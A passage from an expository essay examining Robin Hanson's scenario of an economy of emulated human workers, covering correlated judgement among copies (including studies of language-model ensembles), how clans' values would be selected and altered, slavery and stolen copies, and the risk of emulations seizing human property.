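Hanson's order statistics suggest that this would reduce output only modestly. The ten best people in the world would produce on average about 6 per cent less than the single best, and the 300 best about 17 per cent less. But with *r* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.2, ten clans would raise the number of independent judges from 2 to 4.3. The loss of output would be larger if scientific talent is more unequal than wages suggest. If each standard deviation of ability doubled output, instead of multiplying it by 1.25, ten originals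 would produce about 19 per cent less than the single best, and 300 about 45 per cent less.

### Scientists who never leave the field

Copying could also prevent the turnover that now brings new people into a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used keywords, titles and abstracts to identify 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

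After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, while other scientists published 8.6 per cent more. Both effects grew over at least the next five years. Many of the new authors came from other fields, drew on different literature, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their influence over money or journals to keep them out. In some fields, the star's old collaborators continued to limit entry after the death, especially when they controlled funding or publication.

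A star scientist who can be copied would never have to leave her field. Hanson expects emulations to retire after about a century of experience, but an employer could then replace the scientist with a younger copy of herself. The younger copy might not yet be committed to her predecessor's theory, but she would probably find it just as appealing. Other copies of her might also hold most of the other posts in the field and review one another's work.

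Total publications in a field rose by about 5 per cent after it lost a star, but that estimate is not clearly different from zero, so the study doesn't show that such a loss makes a field more productive overall. The collaborators' losses were large, and the benefit was in the direction and influence of the new work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised in other ways, such as pure mathematics or particle physics, and an economy of emulations would differ from the life sciences far more than those do. Still, if outsiders hesitate to challenge one famous scientist, they might hesitate even more to challenge a million copies of her.

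### What copies of a language model have in common

Researchers cannot yet test copies of a person, but they can run many copies of a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models 529 questions that called for estimates of hard-to-look-up quantities, and collected 2.51 million answers. They then averaged the estimates from teams of 2 to 30 copies of the same model.

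The errors of two copies of a model had a correlation of about 0.91 across questions. By the formula, this makes 30 copies worth 1.1 independent judges. The error of a team of 30 was a median of 1.7 per cent lower than a single copy's, but it would have been at least 74 per cent lower if the copies had shared no error. After three rounds of debate, the copies' answers were 93 per cent less spread out, but their shared error had hardly changed. Accuracy improved slightly, but copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much.

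Teams drawn from five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on seven sets of questions about reasoning and general knowledge. Their results seem more favourable to variety. When agents voted on answers, two that differed in both model and assigned role scored 67.7 per cent, against 65.3 per cent for sixteen identical ones. But the figure for identical agents is an average over the three models. An employer would copy the best available worker, so the comparison with identical copies of the most accurate model is more relevant to an economy of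 emulations.

The same pattern appears when models propose ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four developers 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses based on each paper. They then calculated how many distinct hypotheses the answers amounted to, based on how similar the texts were in meaning. For materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. For biology the numbers were 2.6 and 3.1. With this method, two hypotheses could count as nearly the same even when a small difference would matter in the laboratory.

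A team can also lose variety when its members read each other's work. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) reports an experiment with three models on 11 optimisation problems. Every team made up of only one model scored zero on at least one problem, while the mixed team never did. But after members of a mixed team read one another's full solutions, their proposals became more alike within one round. The evidence that mixing improved scores depends heavily on one problem, but the convergence is a reason for an institution with several clans to collect their opinions before they confer.

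These models are not human minds, so the correlation of 0.9 is not an estimate for emulations. Copies of a model receive the same question with no separate past to draw on, whereas copies of a scientist could spend decades in different laboratories, learn different methods and come to disagree. The arithmetic of averaging still applies to emulations, because it holds for any group of judges with correlated errors. The warning that agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right also still applies.

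Fortuna and Bertalanič also cite earlier psychological research on people, in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped, but less than averaging estimates from different people. Asking the person to think again from a different starting point increased the benefit. Employers of emulations could take this much further by copying a scientist at 20 and sending the copies to different schools. The cost of training could be spread over thousands of later copies, so one original could supply several quite different scientists. How different they would be depends on how much of a person's judgement is already fixed by that age. Employers could test this by giving the copies questions whose answers the examiners already knew.

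### A handful of originals in each field

Even if the economy had several hundred originals, most would not be scientists. Employers would scan and train people for the jobs that employ the most workers, such as management or programming, whereas most research fields are niches. In a passage that *Hanson's Predictions* quotes, Hanson expects large clans to supply the mass markets and smaller clans to serve niches.

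If each occupation had about three clans, a field such as soil chemistry would depend on the judgement of three people. With *c* at 0.2, the three clans would be equivalent to 3.3 independent judges if they were equal in size, and to about 3.0 if they held 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the posts. If only one person in a thousand would think of an idea, the chance that any of the three would think of it is 0.3 per cent.

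Small fields might not have even one specialist of their own. On the earlier figures, if a specialist is 7 per cent better than someone from a related trade, her copies must work about 6,000 careers to repay a $10 million scan and her training. A field with 2,000 posts would instead use copies of, say, a chemist whom employers had chosen for a larger industry, and those copies would have her tastes and blind spots.

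No single laboratory would have much reason to change this, because it would bear the whole cost of hiring from a fourth clan while most of the benefit would go to the rest of the field. A dairy farmer deciding whether to breed from an average bull faces the same problem.

Someone who paid for research across a whole field would have a better reason to buy variety. Scanning ten people for each of 1,000 fields would cost $100 billion, and a trillion workers paid $1.20 an hour would earn that in five minutes.

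## Whose values would steer the economy?

Copies of a scientist share her values as well as her blind spots. Hanson uses "values" to mean all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions. In an economy of emulated workers, values would influence what managers reward, which laws officials write and what clans buy with their savings. Three processes would shape these values: sampling, which determines who the originals are; selection, which makes some clans multiply faster than others; and change after copying, which comes from age, training and deliberate alteration of the emulated brain.

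### Which views would the originals hold?

Suppose employers drew the originals at random. If a share *p* of people hold a view, the chance that none of *n* originals holds it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of people hold the view, the chance that none of 300 originals holds it is about 5 per cent. If 0.1 per cent hold it, the chance rises to about 74 per cent, even though the view would have ten million supporters in a population of 10 billion. The table gives this chance for each of Hanson's estimates of the number of originals.

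| Share of people who hold the view | 36 originals | 300 originals | 1,000 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 70% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 97% | 90% |

Hanson may be right that a few hundred people would supply all the variation in values that the economy needs. But an economy can run well without a moral view that one person in a thousand holds, even if people would miss that view.

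A view can also survive without having much influence. In the earlier example of 300 clans of very unequal size, the effective number of originals is only about 24. Suppose 40 per cent of people hold some political view. If the clans were equal in size, the chance that people with this view would do more than half the work would be less than one in a thousand. With the unequal clans it is about one in six, because the few largest matter so much. If the largest clan's original held a belief that nobody else shared, 16 per cent of the workforce would start out with it.

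Employers would choose people for their ability rather than at random, and this could matter even more. The world's best people at a job are about six standard deviations above the mean in ability. If ability has a correlation of *r* with some attitude, and both follow a normal distribution, these people will on average be 6*r* standard deviations above the mean in that attitude. Suppose the 1 per cent of people who most dislike hierarchy share a view about how firms should be run. If dislike of hierarchy had a correlation of −0.2 with ability, the chance that none of 300 originals held the view would rise from 5 per cent under random choice to about 95 per cent. If the correlation were +0.2, about one original in eight would hold it.

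Requiring consent for the scan could keep even a majority view out of the emulated workforce. Just over half of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey thought that emulation kills the person. Few people who think so would volunteer, so hardly any emulations would start out believing it.

### Which clans would multiply?

Once copying begins, the values of the fastest-growing clans become more common. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled a similar process in a biological population that grows to the limit its environment can support. Families in the model differ in how hard they work, how much they consume and how much they save for their descendants, and those whose choices leave more surviving descendants make up a growing share of the population. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise reproduction with the available resources.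 People then act as if they gave the well-being of each future generation the same weight as their own.

Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that such people would save at the rate that sustains the highest consumption across generations. People in rich Western countries save much less than that. The model describes where selection would eventually lead, and real populations may be far from that point.

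In his 1994 article, Hanson draws on this model and argues that biological generations are too slow to keep up with a changing economy. But clans of emulations could grow as fast as factories built computers for them, and each copy would inherit its values far more exactly than a child does.

Copies cost money, so how well a lineage reproduces would depend on its wealth. Hanson infers that selection would favour the values that give a lineage the highest long-run financial return. Clans that are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and clans that make too many copies because they enjoy the company would eventually lose ground too. He therefore expects emulations to give up "frills" that add too little to long-term productivity, though he does not expect them to become as poor as possible.

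Besides favoring people willing to be spurs, selection would change attitudes to a copy's ending. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to run and has a one-in-five chance of earning $10,000 in a new business. A clan that sends out a hundred copies can expect to turn $100,000 into $200,000, but about 80 of the copies will run out of money and lose their hardware. Hanson compares their loss to being too drunk to remember a party. Clans that share this view would take such opportunities and outgrow clans that refuse them because they see the losses as 80 deaths.

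A clan that gambled all its capital would not do so well. Suppose each venture is equally likely to triple the clan's stake or lose it. If the clan bets everything each time, it has a one in 1,024 chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Its wealth would typically grow by about 6 per cent a round if it bet a quarter of it each time. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, cites a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction favours investors who are very patient, hold accurate beliefs and are cautious in this way. He contrasts them with the impatient, optimistic young men of science fiction.

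The originals would not start out with such preferences. Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that human patience and attitudes to risk evolved among hunter-gatherers. Selection among clans could act only on the variation that remains among their descendants.

How far the thriftiest clans came to dominate would depend on how long the economy lasted. Suppose two clans begin with equal capital. One reinvests all its returns and doubles its capital every month. The other spends a tenth of its returns on art and holidays, so its capital grows only nine-tenths as fast. After two years, about as long as Hanson expects the era to last, the second clan still has 16 per cent of their combined capital. If the first clan's capital doubled every two weeks instead, the second would have about 3 per cent. Clans with a modest taste for art and holidays could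 therefore survive the era, though with a much smaller share of the capital.

The choice of whom to copy changes values much faster. Hanson expects most uploads to soon have the values of the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", because lenders would favour those people. Further change would depend on how quickly people's values shift as they age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

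Biological humans would lose influence for the same reason as the clan that spends a tenth of its returns. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Caplan's *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson expects humans to own a shrinking fraction of all wealth, partly because they are impatient and spend more of their investment income. Caplan replies that humans would own all the wealth because they would own the emulations. The owners' values would then determine what the economy produced, however unusual the workers were.

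### What would the typical emulation be like?

*Introduction* lists dozens of ways Hanson expects emulations to differ from people today. For example, they would be less neurotic, less sexual and less afraid of death, and more religious, law-abiding, patient and honest. Hanson's chapter summaries show where many of these predictions come from.

| Basis of the prediction | Predicted traits |
|---|---|
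| What productive people are like today | Smart, married, religious, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, calm, early-rising |
| Age (most are between 50 and a few hundred years old in their own experience) | More trusting, composed and open; less lying and crime; stronger attachments; weaker gender differences |
| Low income | More concern for honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work; less for sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety |
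| Life as a copy | Grateful to exist, accepting of their place, untroubled by the end of one copy, afraid that someone will steal and run their file |

Correlations from personality research show how much workers selected for productivity might differ from other people. Conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.20 with job performance, so people six standard deviations above the mean in performance would average 1.2 above it in conscientiousness, higher than about 88 per cent of people. By the same calculation, they would be calmer than about 82 per cent of people and more agreeable than about 73 per cent, which is common enough that most of us know someone like this.

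The predictions based on age are plausible for workers aged 60 or 80 but much less certain for workers aged 300, since no one has ever been that old.

Hanson bases the predictions about low income on a difference between rich and poor countries. People in poor countries tend to care more about conformity, security, religion and hard work, while people in rich countries tend to care more about self-direction, tolerance and leisure. He suggests that the rich are less afraid of the dangers that once made people conform. But emulations would be poor without hunger, illness or dirt, and the first ones would remember successful careers in a rich society. They could still fear losing the income that keeps them running, and it is hard to say whether that fear would matter more than these differences.

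The prediction that emulations will be religious also doesn't account for who would volunteer. A believer who thinks that no machine can have a soul would be unlikely to agree to a scan, however productive she was. Hanson expects traditional religions to continue, but he says they would need to clarify their doctrines on death and on the sins of copies.

Caplan, who expects robot-like workers, goes further. Writing for Econlib, he calls it silly to discuss emulations' love lives and religiosity at all.

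Even if Hanson is right about the average, a few hundred people may not resemble it. One reader of his book objected in 2016 that with so few originals, individual peculiarities would matter more than overall trends. This could easily be true within a single occupation. If three clans divide the work 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the workers' average agreeableness will typically differ from the predicted value by about 0.67 standard deviations. The predicted value is only 0.6 standard deviations above the human mean, so the chance that workers in that occupation would be less agreeable on average than ordinary people is nearly one in five.

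Across the whole economy, with an effective number of 24, the typical difference would be only about 0.2 standard deviations, so forecasts about emulations in general are safer than forecasts about emulated lawyers or police officers. Hanson's method gives no prediction for traits unrelated to productivity, such as a taste in music or a grudge against a neighbouring country. Those traits would depend on who the leading originals happened to be.

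### Competition without an audience

Selection might go much further than making workers calm and diligent. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks whether continued competition could remove everything that people value while the economy kept growing. He does not claim that it will. He argues against assuming that evolution tends to produce better forms of life just because it produced us.

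In one of his two scenarios, uploads learn to separate parts of their minds and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only when it does its accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own ability. Others rent modules for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Thinking for oneself becomes a hobby, and more efficient rivals gradually outcompete the uploads that still do it. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

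Bostrom acknowledges that the modules of a mind may work well only with one another, in which case something like a human mind would remain the most efficient unit. He sees no strong reason to be confident of this.

In the other scenario, workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did not stop them. In the future, the greatest advantage might come from constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

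Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that showing off would preserve some play and art. Many such displays exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could prove its abilities with fewer resources. And some displays, such as the deliberate destruction of wealth, have little value in themselves.

Error-checking could make each copy identical to its original, but this would not prevent the outcome. People change as they learn, and some people alive today would already give up leisure to multiply, so their copies would spread without any mutation. The people who still enjoyed life might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero. Bostrom would count that as a disaster too, because others would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

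Bostrom concludes that if this is where competition leads, someone would have to change what it rewards, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that lead worthwhile lives. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so only a *singleton*, his term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could keep such a policy in place. He warns that a singleton could become oppressive and permanent. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2017), who does not share the fear of a future without anyone we would value, finds the paper so cautious that it is hard to disagree with.

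The scenario of constant work is less clearly bad than the one without consciousness. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns readers not to project their own feelings onto an emulated worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but employers would not have copied most people. If the leading clans descend from people who love their work, the workers might be happy. Even then, the world would have lost much of the variety Bostrom values.

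### How far would employers alter their workers?

Selection among unaltered people can go only as far as the most extreme person available. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Book Review*, expects deliberate alteration to go further. He imagines a spectrum from today's world to an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land.

Alexander illustrates the extreme case with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with software. Banks run by software replace its shareholders. Its batteries once powered the cars of parents driving their children to football, and now power trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Output keeps growing, although it no longer serves anyone. Alexander sees an economy of emulations as an early stage of this change, in which people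 keep their jobs but lose some of their humanity.

Hanson already suggests in his book that emulations might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch, and Alexander thinks this would happen almost immediately, since some psychiatric drugs can do it now. Next, he expects simulated stimulants, which could act on selected parts of the brain without harming a body. Engineers could restore a saved copy if anything went wrong, and a worker whose attention began to wander would receive a larger dose. Finally, an employer might control the brain's reward centres and so decide when a worker felt pleasure, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. Workers altered in all these ways would think only about their tasks, and he sees "almost no interesting difference" between their world and the Ascended Economy.

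In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks raise productivity, and the gain does not seem to depend much on how motivated the worker is. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help maintain relationships. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to adapt them to new uses rather than discard them. He gives the example of Alexander, who works full-time as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays. Hanson doubts that Alexander would be much more productive overall if he took drugs to forget sex and stop daydreaming.

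The reply is convincing for jobs like Alexander's, in which people work for years, find their own problems and depend on colleagues. It is weaker for spurs, because a copy that works for an hour and then ends has no use for office friendships. Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour, partly because people need a break after that long. An employer could give the spur a stimulant and leave the long-lived copy unchanged. Since spurs would do most of the work, most working hours could pass in the state Alexander fears, even if the decision-makers still fell in love and daydreamed.

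Hanson's examples show only that some human habits are useful, and employers could keep those and remove the rest. One commenter on his post points out that if engineers altered an emulation to do the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, its copies could take over a whole industry. That advantage is about three times the best worker's lead over the runner-up. The engineers could charge a licence fee on every copy, so many firms would search for such changes.

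Hanson offers no assurances about the long term, and says it is reasonable to worry about what people would lose. His disagreement with Alexander is partly about values, so evidence about productivity could not fully settle it. Hanson thinks most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to see value in emulations like them. Alexander accepts that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world whose workers are really happy to work 18 hours a day, but he still wants to defend his own values, even if they are arbitrary.

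### Would human values make emulations safe?

An emulation might seem easier to trust than other equally capable software because its values come from a human. In 1997 Hanson wrote that a powerful future civilisation might be a glorious place if people like us dominated it, because they would share our values. He then asked whether our descendants would still be like us.

As long as nobody altered the copied brains, every emulation would start with values that some real person held. The shift from the human average would be modest for traits such as conscientiousness, but it could be extreme for attitudes to a copy's ending, because employers would gain from copying people willing to be spurs, even if only one person in a million was. Such people are within the human range, but no society has ever consisted mainly of them.

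Human institutions also depend on what most people fear. The threat of prison would do little to deter a copy that expects to end within the hour and does not mind. Hanson expects clans to be legally liable for what their members do, which would give each clan a reason to control its copies. Such liability would work only if the copies cared about their clan.

The human range also includes dangerous people. A cruel or fanatical original could be as productive as a kind one. Such a person can do only limited harm in one lifetime and one job, but employers might copy her millions of times before they discovered what she was like.

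The reassurance would weaken further once engineers began to alter minds. Hanson argues that the brain's complexity would limit these changes, so emulations would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. The features that support social life, and those that humans share with most other mammals, would last longest. He thinks emulations would be more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. But these are among the activities that Bostrom fears competition would remove, and people could lose them without a dramatic redesign of the brain. Alterations would also begin early, since Hanson's thousand useful tweaks help push wages down in the first place.

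## Who would control the copied workers?

A million copies of a cruel or fanatical worker could do far more harm than one, unless someone had the power to stop them. Whoever controls an emulation's saved file and the computers that run it can decide how many copies work, on what terms, and when each one ends. The clan, a private owner, the investors who paid for the computers, or a state might hold that power.

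### Clans as unions

Hanson expects clans to do for their members some of what unions, employers and families do now. Under its contract, a clan would take a share of each member's wages to repay her training, so a copy could accept a job only if the pay covered that share. Members therefore could not undercut one another without breaking the contract.

Dora drafts 3 per cent more contracts an hour than Ada, so her clan can charge $1.20 a contract, as Ada's does, and keep 3.6 cents an hour for leisure or savings. But a copy of Dora who was about to lose her computer could offer contracts at $1.19, still earn nearly $1.23 an hour, and make copies of herself until she had taken all the clan's clients. One critic told Hanson that a single defector like this would destroy the clan's agreement on price. Her descendants would form a new clan, the next defector would undercut them, and pay would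 fall to the least that anyone in the family would accept. The critic also asked what the clan could threaten her with, since she already expects to die.

Hanson answers that clans without such contracts could not recover their training costs. This explains why every surviving clan would protect some margin, but that margin could be tiny. Learning contract law cost $20,000 in the earlier example. In a trade with twenty jobs, the clan would have only twenty members to watch, but each would have to contribute 5 cents an hour over a full career to cover that cost. If a billion copies shared it, each would owe about a ten-millionth of a cent an hour. A large clan could therefore recover its costs even if defectors eliminated nearly all of Dora's 3.6 cents and its members lost their extra leisure.

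The clan would deter runaways better by threatening the firms that hire them than by threatening the copies themselves. A firm that hires a runaway Dora has assets and a future to lose, so a court could fine it. But in his paper on superorganisms, Shulman points out that firms would be more tempted to use unlicensed copies than they are to use any unlicensed program today, because labour is a much larger share of their costs than software. A clan's bargaining power would therefore depend heavily on how well the state policed other people's computers.

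Control within the clan is a separate problem. Hanson thinks clans are a best case for member control because their members are so alike. His critics offer a counterexample in which every member needs to learn a new technology. The cheapest plan might be for one member to learn it, and for the clan to then end all the others and replace them with new copies of her. If a thousand members had equal votes and cared about their own survival, 999 would have reason to vote against the plan. Members who were calm about endings might accept it, though each would lose years of memories rather than an hour's.

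Outsiders would also try to limit what clans could do. Hanson argues that industrial economies had to weaken family clans because relatives favoured one another over better-qualified strangers. He expects firms and cities to watch for the same favouritism among copies and to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. Avoiding such reliance would be difficult if one clan did 16 per cent of all the work, as in the earlier example of 300 unequal clans. In *Rules*, another chapter of *The Age of Em*, he adds that clans may form political coalitions even more effectively than families do, so the courts would need stronger protection from them.

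### Would owners enslave their workers?

Clans could bargain only if the law let emulations make contracts. Caplan doubts that it would, and argues in five steps that early human control would become lasting slavery:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so legal systems would not either.
2. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke. Without moral or legal barriers, they would choose whatever paid best, and slavery would be one of the options.
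3. Apart from those barriers, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is uncertainty about what they can do, especially if the owner has selected docile ones.
4. Copying would remove the uncertainty. The owner could create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and punish later copies that did worse.
5. Humans would have little reason to give up control later. Kind treatment would cost more as the number of workers grew, and docile workers would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

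An owner who cannot tell whether a slave is idle or unable to do the work may have to reward slaves for doing their best. Caplan's test would work well for drafting contracts, where every copy does similar tasks. It would work less well for research or management, because nobody knows in advance how quickly a capable person could solve a new problem.

Caplan does not believe that emulations would be conscious, so he regards this scenario as a great outcome for humans. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that accurate emulations would be conscious. If they are right, Caplan's scenario would involve torture on an enormous scale.

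Caplan set out his five steps in reply to Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, which distinguishes four ways of dividing control between an owner and a worker. Under full control, the owner directs nearly every action and uses pain to force it, as on galleys and cotton plantations. Under mixed control, slaves decide many details of their work and keep some of the income or status it brings. Owners used this arrangement more in complex jobs and where slaves could easily escape or do damage. Under a debt arrangement, workers choose their own jobs and homes as long as they keep up the payments. Under a ransom arrangement, workers or their associates buy back the owner's rights, often with borrowed money.

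Hanson expects full control to suit only a few emulated jobs, because most would need initiative and attention. He argues that investors would do nearly as well with debt as with mixed control, since slavery itself reduces motivation. He also argues that the first emulations would be successful people who had volunteered for a scan that destroyed their brains, in a world that forbade slavery. Few such people would volunteer if they expected to wake up as slaves. But he admits that attitudes to slavery could change later.

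Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether pain motivates workers. Hanson thinks physical punishment is a poor motivator because it is rare in advanced jobs today. In his review for Econlib, Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan thinks their fear of execution motivated them strongly. The example shows that people can do difficult work under coercion, but not that free scientists would have done worse.

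The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected several of Hanson's historical claims. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but Hansen gives figures from at least 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hansen also disputes Hanson's treatment of indentured servitude as temporary slavery, and his low estimate of how many slave children had white fathers. His correction about credit matters most here. Hanson lists better credit markets among the trends that discourage slavery, because they let owners turn slaves into debtors. But Hansen points out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which buyers used to finance slave purchases. Good credit for emulations could likewise help owners buy workers instead of helping workers buy their freedom.

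Hanson's stronger argument is about wages. As a free worker, Ada earns $1.20 an hour, of which $1 covers her running costs. An owner who enslaved her could save at most 20 cents an hour, and would lose all of that if resentment cut her output by a sixth. The owner would also have to pay for supervision. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* notes that if free emulations earned only 0.1 per cent more than their running costs, a monitoring system that cost 0.1 per cent as much as the worker would leave the owner with no gain.

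None of this protects a worker whose owner enjoys cruelty or has political reasons for wanting slaves. Free choice also doesn't guarantee that workers are treated well. Bostrom and Shulman warn that copies of an unusually compliant person could become a huge exploited underclass, even if that person agreed to everything, because employers would keep asking for more copies.

### Stolen copies

Slavery would be much more profitable if it gave owners workers they could not otherwise hire. Suppose only one person in a thousand would let employers copy them freely for subsistence pay. On the earlier figures, the best person in the world would produce about 30 per cent more than Ada, the best of the volunteers, but might allow only a few well-paid copies. A thief who ran stolen copies of that person for $1 an hour could sell contracts for about 77 cents, before the cost of supervision, while Ada's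 contracts would cost $1.20.

Hanson writes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive emulation could fill "a whole slave sector", so one stolen file would be enough. This weakens his point about volunteers, because a volunteer who chose her first employer could still have her file stolen by someone else. If each of a thousand clans had a one in a thousand chance of losing a file to theft in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 63 per cent. The clan might not notice, since it would still have the original file.

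A thief could restart the victim from the same saved state whenever she resisted. She would wake each time with no memory of what had happened, and the thief could tell her that she was starting an ordinary job. Her rebellion would therefore harm the thief much less than a slave's rebellion harmed a plantation owner.

Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They add that a country's wealth might consist largely of skills stored in digital minds, so a single theft could ruin it. An invader could also capture a country's production by replacing its emulated population and leaving the computers intact.

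Stopping the theft of emulations would require inspecting private computers. Hanson suggests using an isolated police "spur", a copy made for a short task, that would search someone's private data, report only whether it had found a crime, and then end. This could keep the owner's legitimate secrets private, but the police would still have to find every computer able to run an emulation, and someone would have to make sure that the police were not stealing emulations themselves.

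### Who would own the computers?

Free emulations could still work largely for the benefit of other people. Of the $1.20 that Ada earns in an hour, $1 goes on hardware, electricity, cooling and loan repayments. Competition would hold each lender to the going rate of return, but that rate could be very high. Hanson assumes in his book that the economy would double every month. An investment of $1,000 that kept pace would grow to about $4.1 million in a year, and people with no investments would miss out on that gain.

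Humans would own almost everything at first, so Caplan objects to Hanson calling them marginal. If subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of today's wealth, he says, nobody would call them marginalised just because they held no seats on company boards. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson asks how much control shareholders have over public companies today. Shareholders of an emulated firm would probably have less control. If its managers ran at a thousand times human speed and reported to shareholders every quarter, they would experience 250 years between reports.

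Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes debated in 2006 whether ordinary people would benefit at all. Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson had argued that allowing copying could make everyone better off, because the total value of capital would rise even as human labour lost its value. Hughes replied that most people had little reason to expect a share, and proposed a guaranteed basic income. Hanson said his scenario was compatible with either concentrated or widespread ownership, and that he had not predicted which would occur.

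Hanson also asked who would count as poor. Suppose each of a billion copies of Ada has 20 cents an hour left after paying her running costs. Each copy is far poorer than a human retiree with an investment income of $4 an hour, but the clan as a whole has $200 million an hour to spend. If food and rent cost $5 an hour, the retiree might count as the poorest, because each copy can pay for her own survival and the retiree can't. Whether a tax on copies to support humans would take from the rich or the poor therefore depends on whether we compare individual income, clan income or the ability to pay for survival.

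Hughes said he wanted to move wealth from rich to poor regardless of how many copies they had, though he conceded the status of clans was a serious problem. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people, since they would soon diverge. He also thought humans who refused to become emulations would have a weaker claim to aid, because emulations would cost much less to support.

Basic income would be difficult to maintain if every copy qualified. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a rapidly growing population could quickly exhaust the budget. If a government could pay 10 billion humans $10,000 a year each, dividing the same money equally among those humans and a trillion emulations would give each about $99 a year.

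In *Em Redistribution*, a post written while he was finishing the book, Hanson notes that governments often transfer money between households with different incomes, but hardly ever from large families to small ones. He therefore expects little redistribution from big clans to small ones, and expects each clan to mostly handle inequality among its own members. If humans and emulations belonged to the same welfare system, he expects money to flow from humans to emulations, whose individual incomes would be lower. Descendants of people who founded no successful clan would then be supporting the copies of those who did.

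### Would emulations respect human property?

Humans could keep their wealth only as long as emulations respected their property. Hanson compares humans in this economy to retirees today. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because some retirees are their friends and relatives, and partly because doing so would endanger a legal and financial system everyone depends on. Slow, retired emulations would be vulnerable much as humans would be, so they would have their own reasons to defend retirees' property.

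Caplan objects that the arrangement would have to survive for thousands of years of emulated experience within a few human years. If each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance would be about 40 per cent per human year. If the risks are independent, the formula is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*,

where *n* is the number of generations in a human year. A result of 40 per cent requires about 100 generations. At a thousand times human speed, a human year would contain only about 33 generations of 30 years each. The risk would then be 15 per cent in one year and 28 per cent over the two years that the era might last. That is lower than Caplan's estimate but still alarming. To bring the two-year risk down to 1 per cent, the risk in each generation would have to be about one in 6,700.

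The 0.5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the risk could change over time. It might fall after a legal system had protected property for ten generations, or rise if emulations lost their ties to humans as the memory of biological life faded. Hanson's comparison with retirees also has a gap, because a law could easily take property from biological humans while leaving retired emulations alone. Caplan does not expect a seizure, since he thinks employers would select docile workers. He uses the calculation to criticise Hanson's scenario, in which the workers are free, capable and in charge of daily business.

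Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar conclusion without quantifying the risk. If wars and revolutions continued at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. They therefore think human security would require exceptionally stable institutions.

### Superorganisms

A copy of Dora undercuts her clan because she cares more about her own survival than about the clan's plans. Shulman considers the opposite case, a superorganism, which he defines as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could limit its numbers and keep up its prices without going to court, since no member would want to defy the group.

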